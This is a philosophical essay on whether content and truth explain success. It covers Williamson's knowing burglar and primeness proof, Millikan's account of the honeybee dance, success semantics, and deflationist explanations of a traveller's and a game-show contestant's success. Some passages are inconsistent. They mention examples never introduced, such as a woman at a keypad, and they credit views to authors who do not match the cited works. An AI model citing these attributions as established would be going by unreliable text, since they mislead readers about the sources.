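Timothy Williamson has used generality to defend states of mind that are broad in a further way than the ones Putnam and Burge discussed. A person can know that it is raining only if it is raining, so whether she knows it depends on the weather as well as on what determines the content of her thought. Williamson nevertheless holds, in "A State of Mind", the first chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), that knowing is a state of mind in its own right. He thinks that believing truly that it is raining instead combines a state of mind with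 a fact about the weather, and is no more a single state of mind than believing that it is raining while Rome burns.

Williamson's best-known example is a burglar who ransacks a house all night, although he is more likely to be caught the longer he stays. Williamson explains the burglar's persistence by saying that he knew there was a diamond in the house. A true belief alone might not have kept him there. Suppose he had believed that there was a diamond in the house only because he thought it was under the bed, when it was in a cupboard. His belief about the house would have been true, but he would probably have abandoned it once he had looked under the bed.

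*Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009), a blog post, objects that an internal duplicate of the burglar could be just as convinced and still not know. In its example, a wildly improbable quantum event has made the duplicate's belief false, but he searches in exactly the same way. So it seems that the burglar's conviction explains why he kept searching, and that his knowledge adds nothing.

The objection works if we want to know why the burglar went on opening drawers. Williamson used the example to explain how long the search lasted, and conviction can explain that. But conviction alone can't explain why the burglar found a diamond, because his duplicate is equally convinced, opens the same drawers and goes home without one. We could say that the burglar was convinced and that the diamond was there, which is a factorised explanation again. Since explaining his success may still not require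 knowledge, the example helps Peacocke less than it might seem to.

Williamson also appeals to generality. An individualist who isn't satisfied with "he was convinced and the diamond was there" can always add more detail, up to complete physical descriptions of the burglar and his surroundings, which together would guarantee that he knew. Williamson grants that such an explanation would be accurate, but it would be full of irrelevant facts. Drayson's examples are the neurons that control the burglar's eye movements and the way the diamond refracts light. The burglar would have searched for just as long if these had been different, and Williamson thinks including them is "a defect in the explanation".

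Drayson finds the same reasoning in an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has a poor memory and writes important things in a notebook. He looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. We could explain where he ended up by saying that he believed the address was in his notebook and that the address written there was on 53rd Street. But he would have gone to the same place if he had marked the museum on a map or had the address tattooed on his arm. Clark and Chalmers prefer to say that he believed all along that the museum was on 53rd Street. This explanation covers all three cases.

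Egan also appeals to generality, but to argue for narrow states. She says that the less a theory builds into its states about their surroundings, the more cases its generalisations will cover. Both sides can be right, because they generalise over different things. Egan's description of a mechanism applies to it in any surroundings, including the place where light bends. The explanation that mentions seeing applies to any mechanism that makes the hand's movement match the cup's location, whichever side of the table the woman sits on. Egan's kind of generality is more useful for predicting what her arm will do in a strange room, and the other kind is more useful for explaining why she gets the cup so often.

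That doesn't settle the matter in Williamson's favour. Drayson mentions two replies. Stephen Yablo suggests that explanations in terms of knowledge may be too general to explain much, and Bernard Molyneux argues that gaining one explanatory virtue may make up for losing another.

### Can a broad state be split at all?

Williamson also has a proof that some states can't be split into an internal part and an external part. The lecture notes *Williamson’s proof of the primeness of mental states* (2004) set it out for the belief that tigers growl. The proof calls a condition narrow, like a content, if internal duplicates always share it. It adds three more terms:

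- A condition is environmental if it holds in every situation where the surroundings are the same.
- It is composite if it amounts to a narrow condition together with an environmental one.
- It is prime if it is not composite.

The proof looks for a situation that matches one believer on the inside and another on the outside, but in which the person doesn't have the belief. Seeing a cup is an easier example. Suppose that there is a cup on the table and that one of the woman's eyes has a photograph of it held in front of it. The photograph is so good that the light reaching that eye has the same pattern as light from the cup. Consider three situations:

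1. The photograph is in front of her left eye, and her brain is using only the signals from her right eye. She sees the cup.
2. The photograph is in front of her right eye, and her brain is using only the signals from her left eye. Again she sees the cup.
3. The photograph is in front of her right eye, as in the second situation, but her brain is using only the signals from that eye, as in the first. She sees a photograph and doesn't see the cup.

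Suppose seeing the cup amounted to a narrow condition N together with an environmental condition E. She meets N in the first situation, so she also meets it in the third, where she is the same inside. E holds in the second situation, so it also holds in the third, where the surroundings are the same. She would then see the cup in the third situation, but she doesn't, so seeing the cup is prime.

The lecture notes end with the question of whether an individualist could accept this and say that each instance of seeing splits up in its own way. The proof does not rule this out. In the first situation, her brain was using her right eye and light from the cup was reaching that eye. In the second, the same was true of her left eye. Likewise, each successful reach for the cup had its own factorised explanation, but none of these explanations covered all the successes.

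Ruben (2020), in *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination*, points out another limit of the proof, which is that a condition that isn't equivalent to one conjunction may still be equivalent to another. Williamson's proof rules out every conjunction of a purely internal condition and a purely external one, but not a conjunction that adds a third condition about how the inside and the outside are connected. In the first two situations, but not the third, light from the cup was reaching the eye that the woman's brain was using. This condition is neither internal nor environmental in Williamson's sense, but it describes light and an eye, not what anybody represents.

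### Stating the match without content

The individualist can use a condition of the same kind to explain the woman's success rate. The state that sends her hand left usually occurs when the cup is on the left, because light from the cup causes it. Egan's account already includes a similar condition, since she requires the states of a visual system to vary with the features of the scene that the theorist interprets them as representing. The explanation is no longer factorised, because it doesn't state the internal and external facts separately, but it still doesn't appeal to content.

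By Drayson's measure it does as well as the explanation that mentions seeing. On nine reaches in ten, light from the cup sets the state that guides the woman's hand, and she always succeeds. On the others she succeeds half the time. The figures are the same as before because, in this example, the reaches guided in this way are the ones on which she sees the cup. Generality is a reason to prefer both explanations to the simple conjunction, but not to prefer either one to the other.

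Adding content would not change the success rate either. We can calculate how often she will succeed from which way each state sends her hand and how often that state occurs with the cup on that side. Peacocke's argument therefore shows that we need a relation between her states and the cup, but leaves open whether that relation must be representation. Shea's own reply to the factorised explanation also starts from such relations.

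Oron Shagrir's *Content, computation and externalism* argues that content helps to determine which computation a system performs. A system can have several formal structures at once, but only one is its computational structure, and Shagrir thinks that content determines which. For example, a device might have two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, middle or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise middle. If we count only high voltages as 1, the device computes "and". If we count middle voltages as 1 too, it computes "or". If Shagrir is right, an individualist who describes the woman's internal state as a step in a computation may already have relied on its content. He could avoid this by describing the state as a pattern of neural activity, but he would then lose the generality that Egan claims for computational descriptions.

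Peacocke (1999) replied to Egan in *Computation as Involving Content* that only explanations that involve content can answer certain questions about how something happens, and that only they support counterfactuals that involve content. Suppose a hidden mirror makes the cup look as if it is on the woman's left when it is on her right, so she reaches left and misses. One such counterfactual might be "if the cup had looked to be on her left, she would have reached left". This holds for her failed reach as well as for her successes, and it shows what kind of mistake she made. The individualist can replace it with "if she had been in the state that cups on her left usually cause, she would have reached left". That is equally true in the mirror case, but it doesn't mention how anything looks.

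But the replacement depends on the word "usually". When the mirror is there, a cup on the right causes the state, but the individualist still identifies the state by its usual cause. Burge did much the same when he said that the man who sees shadows was representing a shadow even when he was looking at a crack. If having a content just consists in having a certain kind of usual cause, or some similar relation to the world, the individualist has described the content in other words. If content is more than that, Peacocke still has to say how the extra part helps explain why the woman so often gets the cup.

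## The honeybee's dance: contents defined by what makes behaviour succeed

To show that content helps to explain the woman's success at reaching, Peacocke has to say what content consists in. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gave a detailed answer in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, she holds that a state represents whatever had to be the case for behaviour guided by such states to succeed in the past. This defines content in terms of success, and some philosophers think the connection is too close for content to explain success. Millikan's favourite example is the honeybee.

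### From the dance to the nectar

A forager that has found a good patch of flowers flies home and dances on the vertical comb inside the hive. She runs in a straight line while waggling her body, then goes back to the start and repeats the run. Other bees follow her movements and then fly out. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the number of waggles depends on how far away the food is. If she runs 30 degrees to the right of straight up, her followers fly 30 degrees to the right of the sun.

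Other things influence the bees that follow the dance. According to *How Animals Communicate*, the dance also reflects how desirable the food is, which may depend on the nectar's sugar content, and the smells of nectar and pollen help recruit bees to a new source. When food is plentiful, returning foragers often don't dance.

As with the woman at the keypad, the causes inside the bees explain which way a follower flew but not why the bee found nectar there.

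### How past success gives the dance a content

Millikan's account starts from biological functions. Kidneys have many effects, such as taking up room in the body, but their function is to filter waste from the blood, because that effect explains why natural selection favoured them. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, sets out how Millikan and others get from functions to contents. Applied to the dance, the steps are these:

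1. The producer is the mechanism in the forager that turns her experience of the trip into a dance.
2. The consumer is the mechanism in the other bees that turns the dance into a flight. The two mechanisms evolved together, and each depends on the other to do its job.
3. The consumer has the function of getting bees to nectar, because doing so helped ancestral colonies to survive and reproduce.
4. When ancestral bees followed a dance 30 degrees to the right of vertical, they flew 30 degrees to the right of the sun. This helped the colony when there was nectar in that place and wasted energy when there wasn't.
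5. The presence of nectar in that place therefore explains the successes, and so it is what the dance represents.

The condition in step 5 doesn't have to hold most of the time. Very few sperm ever meet an egg, but sperm still exist today because some did. Millikan calls the circumstances of such successes "Normal", with a capital letter to show that she doesn't mean "usual".

The condition has to be specific to the dance. Every successful flight also required air and gravity, whatever the dance was. Only the nectar's required location differed between dances.

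If no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, that dance has no past successes to give it a content. Millikan answers that natural selection favoured a rule covering the whole range of dances. If a bee turns her run by 10 degrees, the place where nectar has to be for the flight to succeed also turns by 10 degrees, so the rule gives a content even to a dance that no bee has performed before. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, points out that it is trivial for some mapping between dances and places to exist, since even ten dances and ten places have more than three million one-to-one mappings. He argues that the functions alone determine which mapping gives the contents.

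The same rule allows a dance to be false. Suppose cows eat the flowers while the forager is still dancing, or she is ill and dances at 60 degrees when the nectar is at 30. Her followers may do exactly what their ancestors did and still find nothing, because the condition that made such flights succeed doesn't hold. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* observes that a producing device may have to work in abnormal conditions, and what it produces may then be unable to perform its function.

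If representing something just means correlating with it, it is harder to explain how a representation could be wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who puts on image-flipping glasses and reaches left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so correlation gives us no reason to say that she misrepresents anything. Mann and Pain accordingly distinguish natural covariation from a mapping defined by functions, and they think that only the mapping can make states true or false.

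Contents of this kind are broad. A hive of bees could be exactly like ours but have ancestors that lived among plentiful flowers in a dry country and danced only for water. On Millikan's account, their dance at 30 degrees would represent water in that direction, and it would be false if there were only nectar there.

### The frog's fly

To apply the account, we have to decide which success to explain. A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter throws. A state in its brain triggers the snap, and this state might represent food or only a small dark moving thing.

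If a snap succeeds whenever the tongue hits its target, the frog's state represents something small, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. If a snap succeeds only when it feeds the frog, the state represents food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Millikan's account favours food because it bases content on what explains the survival of the frog's ancestors, and catching things helped them survive only when those things nourished them.

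Not everyone accepts that benefits alone should determine content. Withrington, drawing on the philosopher Karen Neander, requires that what an animal signal represents also help cause the sender to produce it. A rule like this would count against "food" in the frog's case if a fly's being nutritious plays no part in triggering the snap. Karl Bergman instead suggests accepting that some representations have no fully determinate content, much as a vague word has no sharp boundary.

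The choice affects what the content can explain. Saying that the frog correctly detected food explains why it got a meal. If we say only that it correctly detected a small dark thing, we have to add that most small dark things around the pond are flies to explain the meal. The second explanation is longer but no less true, and it is close to the factorised explanation that individualists prefer.

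### Beliefs, desires and locked cupboards

People have beliefs about train times and biscuits, and natural selection could hardly have fixed the contents of such beliefs one by one. In a related theory, success semantics, behaviour succeeds when it gets the agent what it wants. The theory goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that behaving in this way is what it means for the chicken to believe they are poisonous. He didn't extend the idea to beliefs that people express in words.

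J. T. Whyte extended it in 1990, proposing that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions the belief and a desire together cause will fulfil that desire. Suppose a man believes that the biscuits are in the cupboard. If he wants to eat one, he will open the cupboard, and if he wants to keep them from his children, he will lock it. Both actions will get him what he wants if the biscuits are in the cupboard, so that is what he believes. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) presents Whyte's theory as an account of broad content.

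But the man may be right about the biscuits and still fail because he is wrong about where the cupboard is. The standard reply is to look at many actions together, which Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, compares to solving simultaneous equations. The belief about the biscuits combines with one set of beliefs when he wants to eat them and another when he wants to hide them. If each combination guarantees success when all its beliefs are true, we can work out what the belief about the biscuits contributes to all of them.

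Robert Brandom objected in 1994 that having only true beliefs doesn't guarantee success. Someone may have locked the cupboard without the man's knowledge. The man has no false belief about the lock, because he has never thought about it. He also couldn't have a belief about every possible obstacle, since there seems to be no end to them.

Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that this belief can't do what Whyte needs. If it is a belief we must have before we are motivated to act, it may not exist. The man must lack the belief that the cupboard is locked, but that doesn't mean he believes it is unlocked, and people often try things they think might not work. If we instead define it as whatever further belief would guarantee success when true, it guarantees success only by definition. Brandom had already complained that the principle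 becomes trivial once we add such a belief.

Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel tried to supply the missing beliefs in a less demanding form. They hold that someone who intentionally does something implicitly knows that none of the possible obstacles is present, even if he has never considered them. When the man takes a biscuit from the cupboard, his success would justify him in judging that it wasn't locked. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that this gives him the belief when he succeeds, whereas Whyte's principle needs him to have it when the cupboard is locked and he fails. Dokic and Engel would then have to explain his failure by a false belief that the cupboard was unlocked, but failing doesn't justify him in judging that it was.

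González de Prado Salas thinks the problem would remain even if people did have beliefs that ruled out every obstacle. Suppose you believe that the water in a pot is boiling, and you use it to cook pasta. You will succeed only if the pasta isn't rotten. To show that fresh pasta isn't part of what you believe, we can look at another action based on the same belief, such as using the water to set the 100-degree mark on a thermometer. Rotten pasta wouldn't spoil that, though a lot of salt in the water would. But both actions would fail if someone knocked over the pot, or if the air pressure were so low that the water boiled at a much lower temperature. We can look for a third action that avoids these obstacles, but nothing guarantees that the actions a person is actually disposed to perform will separate the content of her belief from all the other conditions of success. The problem is even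 bigger for young children and animals, who can act on a belief in only a few ways.

Nanay gives up the claim that truth guarantees success. He also restricts the theory to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide an action, such as a representation of an apple's position and size when you reach for it. Such a state has the correctness condition C, he proposes, if C makes the action it guides more likely to succeed:

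P(success | C) > P(success | not C).

This has to hold whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. (Nanay adds a clause to ensure that the action is, for example, grasping the apple and not just reaching towards it.) An apple might explode when you touch it, but knowing where it is still improves your chances of success.

Too many conditions improve the chances of success. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog in the northern hemisphere that aims its tongue at a certain spot. It is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is in the northern hemisphere, but no one would say that the frog represents hemispheres. He adds that a fly slightly to the right of the spot would also raise the probability of success, because the wind might blow the tongue that way, whereas a fly that isn't there could be anywhere in the universe. This example is less convincing, because if frogs usually aim well,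 there is usually a fly at the spot, and a fly slightly to the right makes success less likely than usual.

Choosing the condition that raises the probability of success most would bring back the problem of obstacles. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is at the spot and there is no gust of wind than if the fly is merely at the spot, and more likely still if no leaf is falling in between, and so on. The condition that raises the probability most would guarantee success, which Nanay was trying to avoid.

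González de Prado Salas suspects that Millikan has a similar problem. We saw that the dance doesn't represent gravity, since every successful flight needed it. But a successful flight also needs a clear path, and the path that has to be clear changes with the dance. If the bee turns her run by 10 degrees, the path turns by 10 degrees. Millikan could answer that nectar fed the colony, while a clear path only allowed the bees to reach it. This is plausible, but it relies on distinguishing what explains a success from what merely makes it possible. In discussing a related theory by Simon Blackburn, González de Prado Salas doubts that anyone can draw that distinction independently of our interests.

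If a dance's content had to include all the obstacles, the dance would be true only when the flight was bound to succeed. Saying that the bees succeeded because the dance was true would then explain almost nothing.

### The circularity objection

Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that theories like Millikan's have this problem even if they can keep the obstacles out. We ordinarily think of truth as what he called a "fuel for success". But he wrote that if a representation's correspondence to the world is to explain success, "it must be conceptually distinct from the fact of success". Theories that define content by success may not keep the two distinct. On Millikan's account, the bees found nectar because the dance was true, and the dance was true because the condition in which such flights succeed was met. So we seem to have said only that the bees succeeded because the condition for success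 was met.

Shea developed the objection in "Consumers Need Information" (2007). Artiga reports that Shea compared such explanations to the joke in Molière's play where a would-be doctor says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to make people sleepy. Similarly, if we define pain as whatever makes people avoid things, we can't then explain why someone avoids a hot stove by saying that it causes her pain.

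Shea allowed that "the dance was true" has some explanatory value, because it rules out that the bees found the nectar by luck or with the help of something else. But he thought the explanation was thin, because it doesn't explain why acting on a true dance leads to nectar ("it just did in the past, and it does still") and only places the flight in a pattern of earlier successes.

Artiga defends Millikan by pointing out that the successes that fix the dance's content are all in the past. The success we want to explain isn't among them, so the definition doesn't presuppose it. He compares this to biologists' distinction between an adaptation and a trait that is adaptive now. Elephants' tusks are adaptations because they helped elephants in the past, even though poachers have since made them a liability. Similarly, saying what a dance represents doesn't imply that the flight will succeed.

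This answers the charge that the definition is strictly circular, but it doesn't show that content explains the success. The history of tusks explains why elephants have them, but a tusk helps an elephant dig today because of its length and hardness. Similarly, suppose a swarm of bees exactly like an existing one came into being by chance, with no ancestors. On Millikan's account their dances would have no content, yet they would find just as much nectar in the same meadow. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* makes a similar, general objection to theories on which content consists in causal connections between representations and the world. It argues that these connections are irrelevant to explaining practical success.

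Artiga's argument from new dances is stronger. If no bee has danced at 84 degrees before, the first successful flight after such a dance doesn't just repeat a past success. We can explain its success by a rule that covers both new and old dances. This is clearly better than appealing to a dormitive virtue, because someone who knows the rule can work out where the bees will go and where the nectar has to be for the flight to succeed. But we could state the rule without mentioning content: foragers dance at the angle at which they found nectar, and followers fly at the angle of the dance.

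He also argues that truth would still explain something even if the definition of content were circular. A dance is true if the nectar is where the dance represents it as being, and whether it is there doesn't depend on anyone's success. Calling a dance true therefore states a fact about where the nectar is, so I don't think it is an empty label like "dormitive virtue".

But that fact is also the external part of the factorised explanation, so an individualist can explain a single successful flight just as well without using the word "true".

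Fisher, in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success*, reverses Godfrey-Smith's argument. Fisher holds that attributions of content explain success well, but only if a theory defines content partly by success. Without that link, a dance might represent whatever correlated with it most closely, perhaps a pattern of activity in the dancer's own brain. The dance could then be true when there was no nectar anywhere, and its truth would be a poor guide to whether the followers would find any. Fisher's argument gives us a reason to want contents that matter to success, but it doesn't show that they explain more than the location of the nectar does.

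### Adding a condition on how the dance is produced

Shea's own remedy was to keep Millikan's conditions and add one about the producer. In what he called infotel-semantics, a state R represents a condition C only if R also carries information about C, meaning that

chance(C | R) > chance(C | not R).

This has to hold for some common natural reason, within some region and period, and the fact that R carried the information has to be part of the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists. The inequality doesn't mention success, so content no longer depends only on the results of using the representation.

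Suppose that each morning there is nectar in just one of twelve directions, all equally likely. One forager dances, and she gets the direction right three times in four, with her errors spread evenly over the other directions. The chance that there is nectar in a given direction is then 75% when she dances for it and about 2% when she dances for a different one. Because the dance carries this information, bees that follow her will find nectar on 75% of mornings, whereas bees that flew off at random would find it on about 8%.

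Artiga objects that states carry information of this kind too easily. Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* fly towards the flashes of females, but a predatory firefly imitates the flashes and eats the males that come. A flash therefore raises both the chance that a mate is nearby and the chance that a predator is. Artiga doubts that carrying information can explain why a male succeeds if the same state carries information about what would make him fail. But one correlation can explain how often males find mates, and the other how often they get eaten.

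Artiga's other objection is that false dances carry the same information as true ones. When the forager is wrong, her dance still belongs to a type that is right 75% of the time, so the information can't explain why the bees succeeded on Monday and failed on Tuesday. He is right, but this counts against Shea only if we want to explain a single flight rather than the bees' success over a whole summer.

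New dances raise a further problem for Shea's conditions. Suppose a bee dances at 84 degrees for the first and only time, and there is no nectar there. That dance has never correlated with nectar at that place, so by Shea's conditions it has no content and can't be false. He could reply that the angle of the dance correlates with the direction of nectar over the whole range of angles, including some that no bee has used. He would then have to apply his condition to the system of dances as a whole, much as Millikan does with her rule. His later theory, which uses exploitable relations and task functions, doesn't depend on evolutionary history alone.

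Millikan replied to Shea that we can explain a success by the truth of the representation behind it without mentioning natural information. She thinks we need natural information to explain what feeds simple representational systems. This division is sensible for a single flight, but it leaves out reliability. Suppose the climate changes, and most flowers now close before the followers can reach them. The bees' history is the same, so their dances have the same contents as before, but most are now false. Contents that depend on past success can't by themselves explain why bees succeed often in one summer and rarely in another, but a correlation that holds at the time can.

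We may wonder why this correlation should be called representation. In *Upon Further Reflection*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner said that talk of bees having a language and conveying information may be useful in casual conversation but adds nothing to an explanation by natural selection. Millikan can accept part of this, since on her account facts about natural selection give the dance its content. Correlation alone doesn't determine that content, because a dance that correlates with nectar may correlate just as well with the cows that graze among the flowers. The bees' history makes finding nectar, rather than meeting cows, count as success.

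## A traveller with true beliefs: explaining repeated success

Millikan's critics doubted that the truth of a dance could explain the bees' success if success had helped to determine what the dance meant. A wider debate about truth raises a similar question for people. When someone with true beliefs keeps succeeding, does the truth of those beliefs help explain her success, or are the facts they are about enough to explain it?

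The philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a traveller, Ophelia, who finds her way around Elsinore with a map. She almost never gets lost, whether she is going to the brook, the chapel, the cliffs or the graveyard, and the natural explanation is that her map is accurate. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* supposes that she has memorised the map, so that it is now a set of beliefs about where things are. This avoids complications about map-reading.

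### What Putnam and Field wanted from truth

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) distinguished understanding a language from succeeding by using it. He thought we can explain what goes on in speakers' heads when they understand a sentence by how they use and confirm it, without appealing to truth. But people who use language also tend to get what they want, and he thought we need truth and reference to explain that. On his view, speakers succeed because they "mirror the world", by which he meant that they build a symbolic representation of their surroundings. He gave a fuller argument in "Reference and Understanding" (1978).

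Hartry Field had a different reason for wanting beliefs to have truth conditions, which are the conditions in which they would be true. We use other people's beliefs as evidence, as well as explaining them. Suppose Ophelia comes home believing that the bridge by the chapel has collapsed. Her brother hasn't left the house, but he can learn about the bridge from her if he knows what would make her belief true and that her beliefs about such things are usually true. A description of her brain that predicted all her movements wouldn't tell him either of these things.

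He might seem to need less than this, since we learn the temperature from a thermometer without supposing that it believes anything. Tolliver compares a person who knows something to a properly working thermometer. The comparison suggests to him that knowledge might be a more direct relation between mind and world that doesn't depend on what beliefs mean. However, most theories that explain knowledge by reliability assume that beliefs have truth conditions.

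A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high can still be a good guide, because we can subtract two. If Ophelia always confused left and right, her brother could still use her false beliefs to learn where things were, by swapping the sides. So her beliefs don't have to be true to be useful to him. But he has to know what she believes before he can correct for the error, and she may come home with a belief she has never had before, so he can't rely on a record of how things were when she last had it. Field's argument therefore supports truth conditions better than it supports truth itself.

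### One trip without the word "true"

Deflationists deny that truth is a property we need in order to explain anything. On their view, all there is to know about truth comes from statements such as "the proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white". The word "true" is useful because it lets us generalise. For example, a man who trusts Alice but has forgotten what she told him yesterday can still say that everything she said was true.

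Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, calls his version of this view minimalism, and he gave what became the standard deflationist account of success. Whitcomb (2004), in *Kitcher, Correspondence, and Success*, applies it to Ophelia's walk to the brook. In slightly plainer words, it runs:

1. Ophelia wants to get to the brook.
2. She believes that if she follows the path past the willows, she will get to the brook.
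3. If she wants this and believes this, she will follow the path past the willows.
4. So she follows the path past the willows.
5. Her belief is true.
6. So it is true that if she follows the path past the willows, she will get to the brook.
7. It is true that if she follows the path past the willows, she will get to the brook, if and only if following that path will get her to the brook.
8. So if she follows the path past the willows, she will get to the brook.
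9. So she gets to the brook.

The word "true" occurs only in lines 5, 6 and 7. We can delete those three lines, treat line 8 as a premise, and still reach line 9. The explanation then consists of a desire, a belief, a tendency to act on them, and a fact about where a path goes.

Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, explains why this account is so attractive before going on to criticise it. For a deflationist, calling Ophelia's belief true just amounts to asserting lines 2 and 8 together, so the explanation already includes everything that "her belief was true" could add. Lines 3 and 8 need explanations of their own, but these can be given without mentioning truth. Line 3 follows from a general law that rational people, other things being equal, do what they believe will get them what they want. Line 8 holds because of how someone laid out the paths.

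The deflationist can explain Ophelia's walks to the chapel, the cliffs and everywhere else in the same way. "She succeeds because her beliefs are true" is then a way of asserting all these explanations at once.

### A list of trips and a pattern

Explaining each of Ophelia's successes may not explain why she succeeds so regularly. *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* compares this to the ratio of males to females in a population. We could explain why each male is male and each female is female without explaining the ratio. The explanations of Ophelia's past walks also wouldn't give us any reason to expect her to find a place she has never visited.

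Suppose her map shows twelve places. She can travel from any of them to any other, which makes 132 trips, so the deflationist's list has 132 entries. But all of these trips depend on twelve beliefs about where things are. If she is wrong about the graveyard, we should expect trouble on the 22 trips that start or end there and not on the other 110. Someone who had only the list, with a separate fact about a path in each entry, would have no reason to expect the failures to be confined to trips that start or end at one place.

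Horwich tried to cover background beliefs like these by saying that a belief about how to get something, such as the one in line 2, is more likely to be true if we infer it from true premises. According to *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, he needs to show that true premises are better than false ones in this respect, but he gives no argument for it. False premises sometimes do just as well. A traveller who thinks that the sun circles the earth will still correctly infer that walking towards the sunset will take her west. People also seem to act on what they see or imagine without first inferring a belief about how to get what they want.

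Kitcher's own objection was that the list leaves a coincidence unexplained. Ophelia's beliefs and desires lead her to take a certain path, and a certain path will take her to the brook. We can explain each fact separately, but we also want to know why the two paths are the same, trip after trip. Kitcher thought that deflationists miss this problem because they describe Ophelia's beliefs and her surroundings in the same words. In his view, the symbols in her mind refer to the willows and the brook because of causal relations between them. He took truth to be a substantial property built on these relations, which explains why the path she chooses is the path that works.

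Whitcomb replies that deflationists can find something the successes have in common. If several people use the map to get from the castle to the brook, they all believe that the map is accurate and that it shows a line joining the castle, the willows and the brook. This reply helps more with many people who make the same trip than with one person who makes many different trips, because a belief about the way to the brook won't help her reach the cliffs.

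A better reply to Kitcher, in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, is that the relations determining what Ophelia's map is about would be the same if the map were wrong. Her symbol for the graveyard has to refer to the graveyard even when it's in the wrong place on the map, or she wouldn't be mistaken about the graveyard. So these relations can't explain why she arrives instead of getting lost.

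Another causal relation can help explain it. Whoever drew the map presumably walked around Elsinore and marked things where they were, so if the graveyard had been somewhere else, the mark would have been somewhere else too. This explains why her beliefs are accurate, just as the manager's weekly emails explained why the woman at the keypad kept getting in. But a deflationist can accept this whole explanation.

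### The lucky contestant

Gamester used the worry about coincidence to argue against deflationism. In his imaginary game show, the host puts a cheque for a million pounds into box X or box Y, and the contestants, who know which box it is in, only have to choose the right one.

- Alison's host puts the cheque in box X. She chooses box X and wins the money.
- Bryan's host also puts the cheque in box X, but someone secretly moves it to box Y. He chooses box X and wins nothing.
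- Callum's cheque is secretly moved in the same way, and he also chooses box X. But an eccentric billionaire in the audience loves box X, and she is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds.

Unlike Alison's success, Callum's is a coincidence. When something is a coincidence, Gamester argues, the best we can do is explain its parts separately. If two strangers look alike, for example, we can explain each one's appearance separately. But if they are sisters, those separate explanations leave out the most important fact, which is that they are related.

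Horwich's lines fit Callum as well as they fit Alison. He wants a million pounds, he believes that choosing box X will get him a million pounds, and it does. So if these lines were the whole explanation of Alison's success, her success would be as much a coincidence as his.

Someone who thinks truth is a substantial property can add that actions based on true beliefs tend to succeed. This covers Alison but not Callum, who wrongly believed the cheque was in box X. Gamester thinks a deflationist can't add this generalisation, because for a deflationist it only summarises the individual explanations, and a summary can't explain what it summarises.

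The deflationist could point out that choosing box X made Alison rich because the cheque was there, whereas it made Callum rich because of the billionaire. But this difference isn't enough to explain why only Callum's success was a coincidence. If Callum had known about the billionaire and had chosen box X for that reason, his money would still have come from the billionaire, but his success wouldn't have been a coincidence. Alison's success wasn't a coincidence because her choice worked for the reasons she thought it would, and Gamester holds that a deflationist can't use this match between beliefs and facts to explain anything.

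*Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* suggests that natural selection could also explain why the actions we choose are so often the ones that work, since animals that keep failing to get what they want tend to die before they reproduce. Gamester answers that this explains why we have ways of forming beliefs that produce useful ones, but not what makes those beliefs useful. Similarly, we can say that a cheetah's legs were selected for speed without knowing what about them makes it fast. The obvious answer for beliefs is that they are useful because they are true.

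### A law without the word "true"

Wrenn (2021), in *Deflating the Success-Truth Connection*, accepts that a list of explanations isn't enough but thinks deflationists can do better. He compares the problem to explaining why a ball accelerated. A force of 2 N accelerates a 4 kg ball at 0.5 m/s² and an 8 kg ball at 0.25 m/s². We could give each ball its own rule, but the law F = ma shows that both accelerated for the same reason.

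To find a similar law for belief, Wrenn distinguishes two things we might mean by "her belief was true". We might mean that a certain proposition was true and that she believed it. Or we might mean that her belief-state, the vehicle, had the general property of having a true content. Horwich dealt only with the first. The second is what Ophelia's trips have in common, and Wrenn derives its connection with success from a claim about the nature of belief:

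For any p, any person's belief that p disposes that person to act as if p.

To act as if p is to do things that would ordinarily succeed if p. It follows that:

If someone acts on her belief that p, and p is the case, she ordinarily achieves her goal.

The word "true" doesn't appear in this law. The letter p stands in for a whole sentence, such as "the brook is past the willows", rather than a name. English has no convenient way to generalise over whole sentences, so we say "true beliefs tend to lead to success". Wrenn thinks the word "true" is for making such generalisations, and that we can need it to state a law even if it doesn't stand for a substantial property.

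The law also supports claims about what would have happened otherwise, which Michael Lynch, another critic of deflationism, had asked for. For example, if the brook had been behind the chapel and Ophelia had believed it was, she would have gone there and found it.

Wrenn says the law also separates Alison from Callum, because no law connects false beliefs with success. That reason isn't enough, because Callum acted on a true belief as well as the false belief that the cheque was in box X. He believed that choosing box X would get him a million pounds, and Gamester admits that this was true. To exclude Callum, Wrenn has to require that all the beliefs that led to the action be true. Gamester needs the same requirement for his own generalisation, so the example no longer supports either view over the other.

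Even this requirement doesn't exclude every kind of luck. Suppose someone moved Alison's cheque to box Y and a second person moved it back before she chose. The beliefs she acted on were all true, but she won only because of a person she knew nothing about. To distinguish this from an ordinary win, we need to know how her belief was connected to the cheque's location. We can't learn that from the fact that her belief was true, whether or not truth is a substantial property.

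It is also unclear how much the law explains. Wrenn defines acting as if p in terms of what would succeed if p, which brings him close to success semantics, and he relies on the word "ordinarily" to allow for cases like locked cupboards, where someone acts on true beliefs and still fails. Given the law, we can expect Ophelia to succeed when her beliefs are true, but we still need the history of her map to explain why they are true so often.

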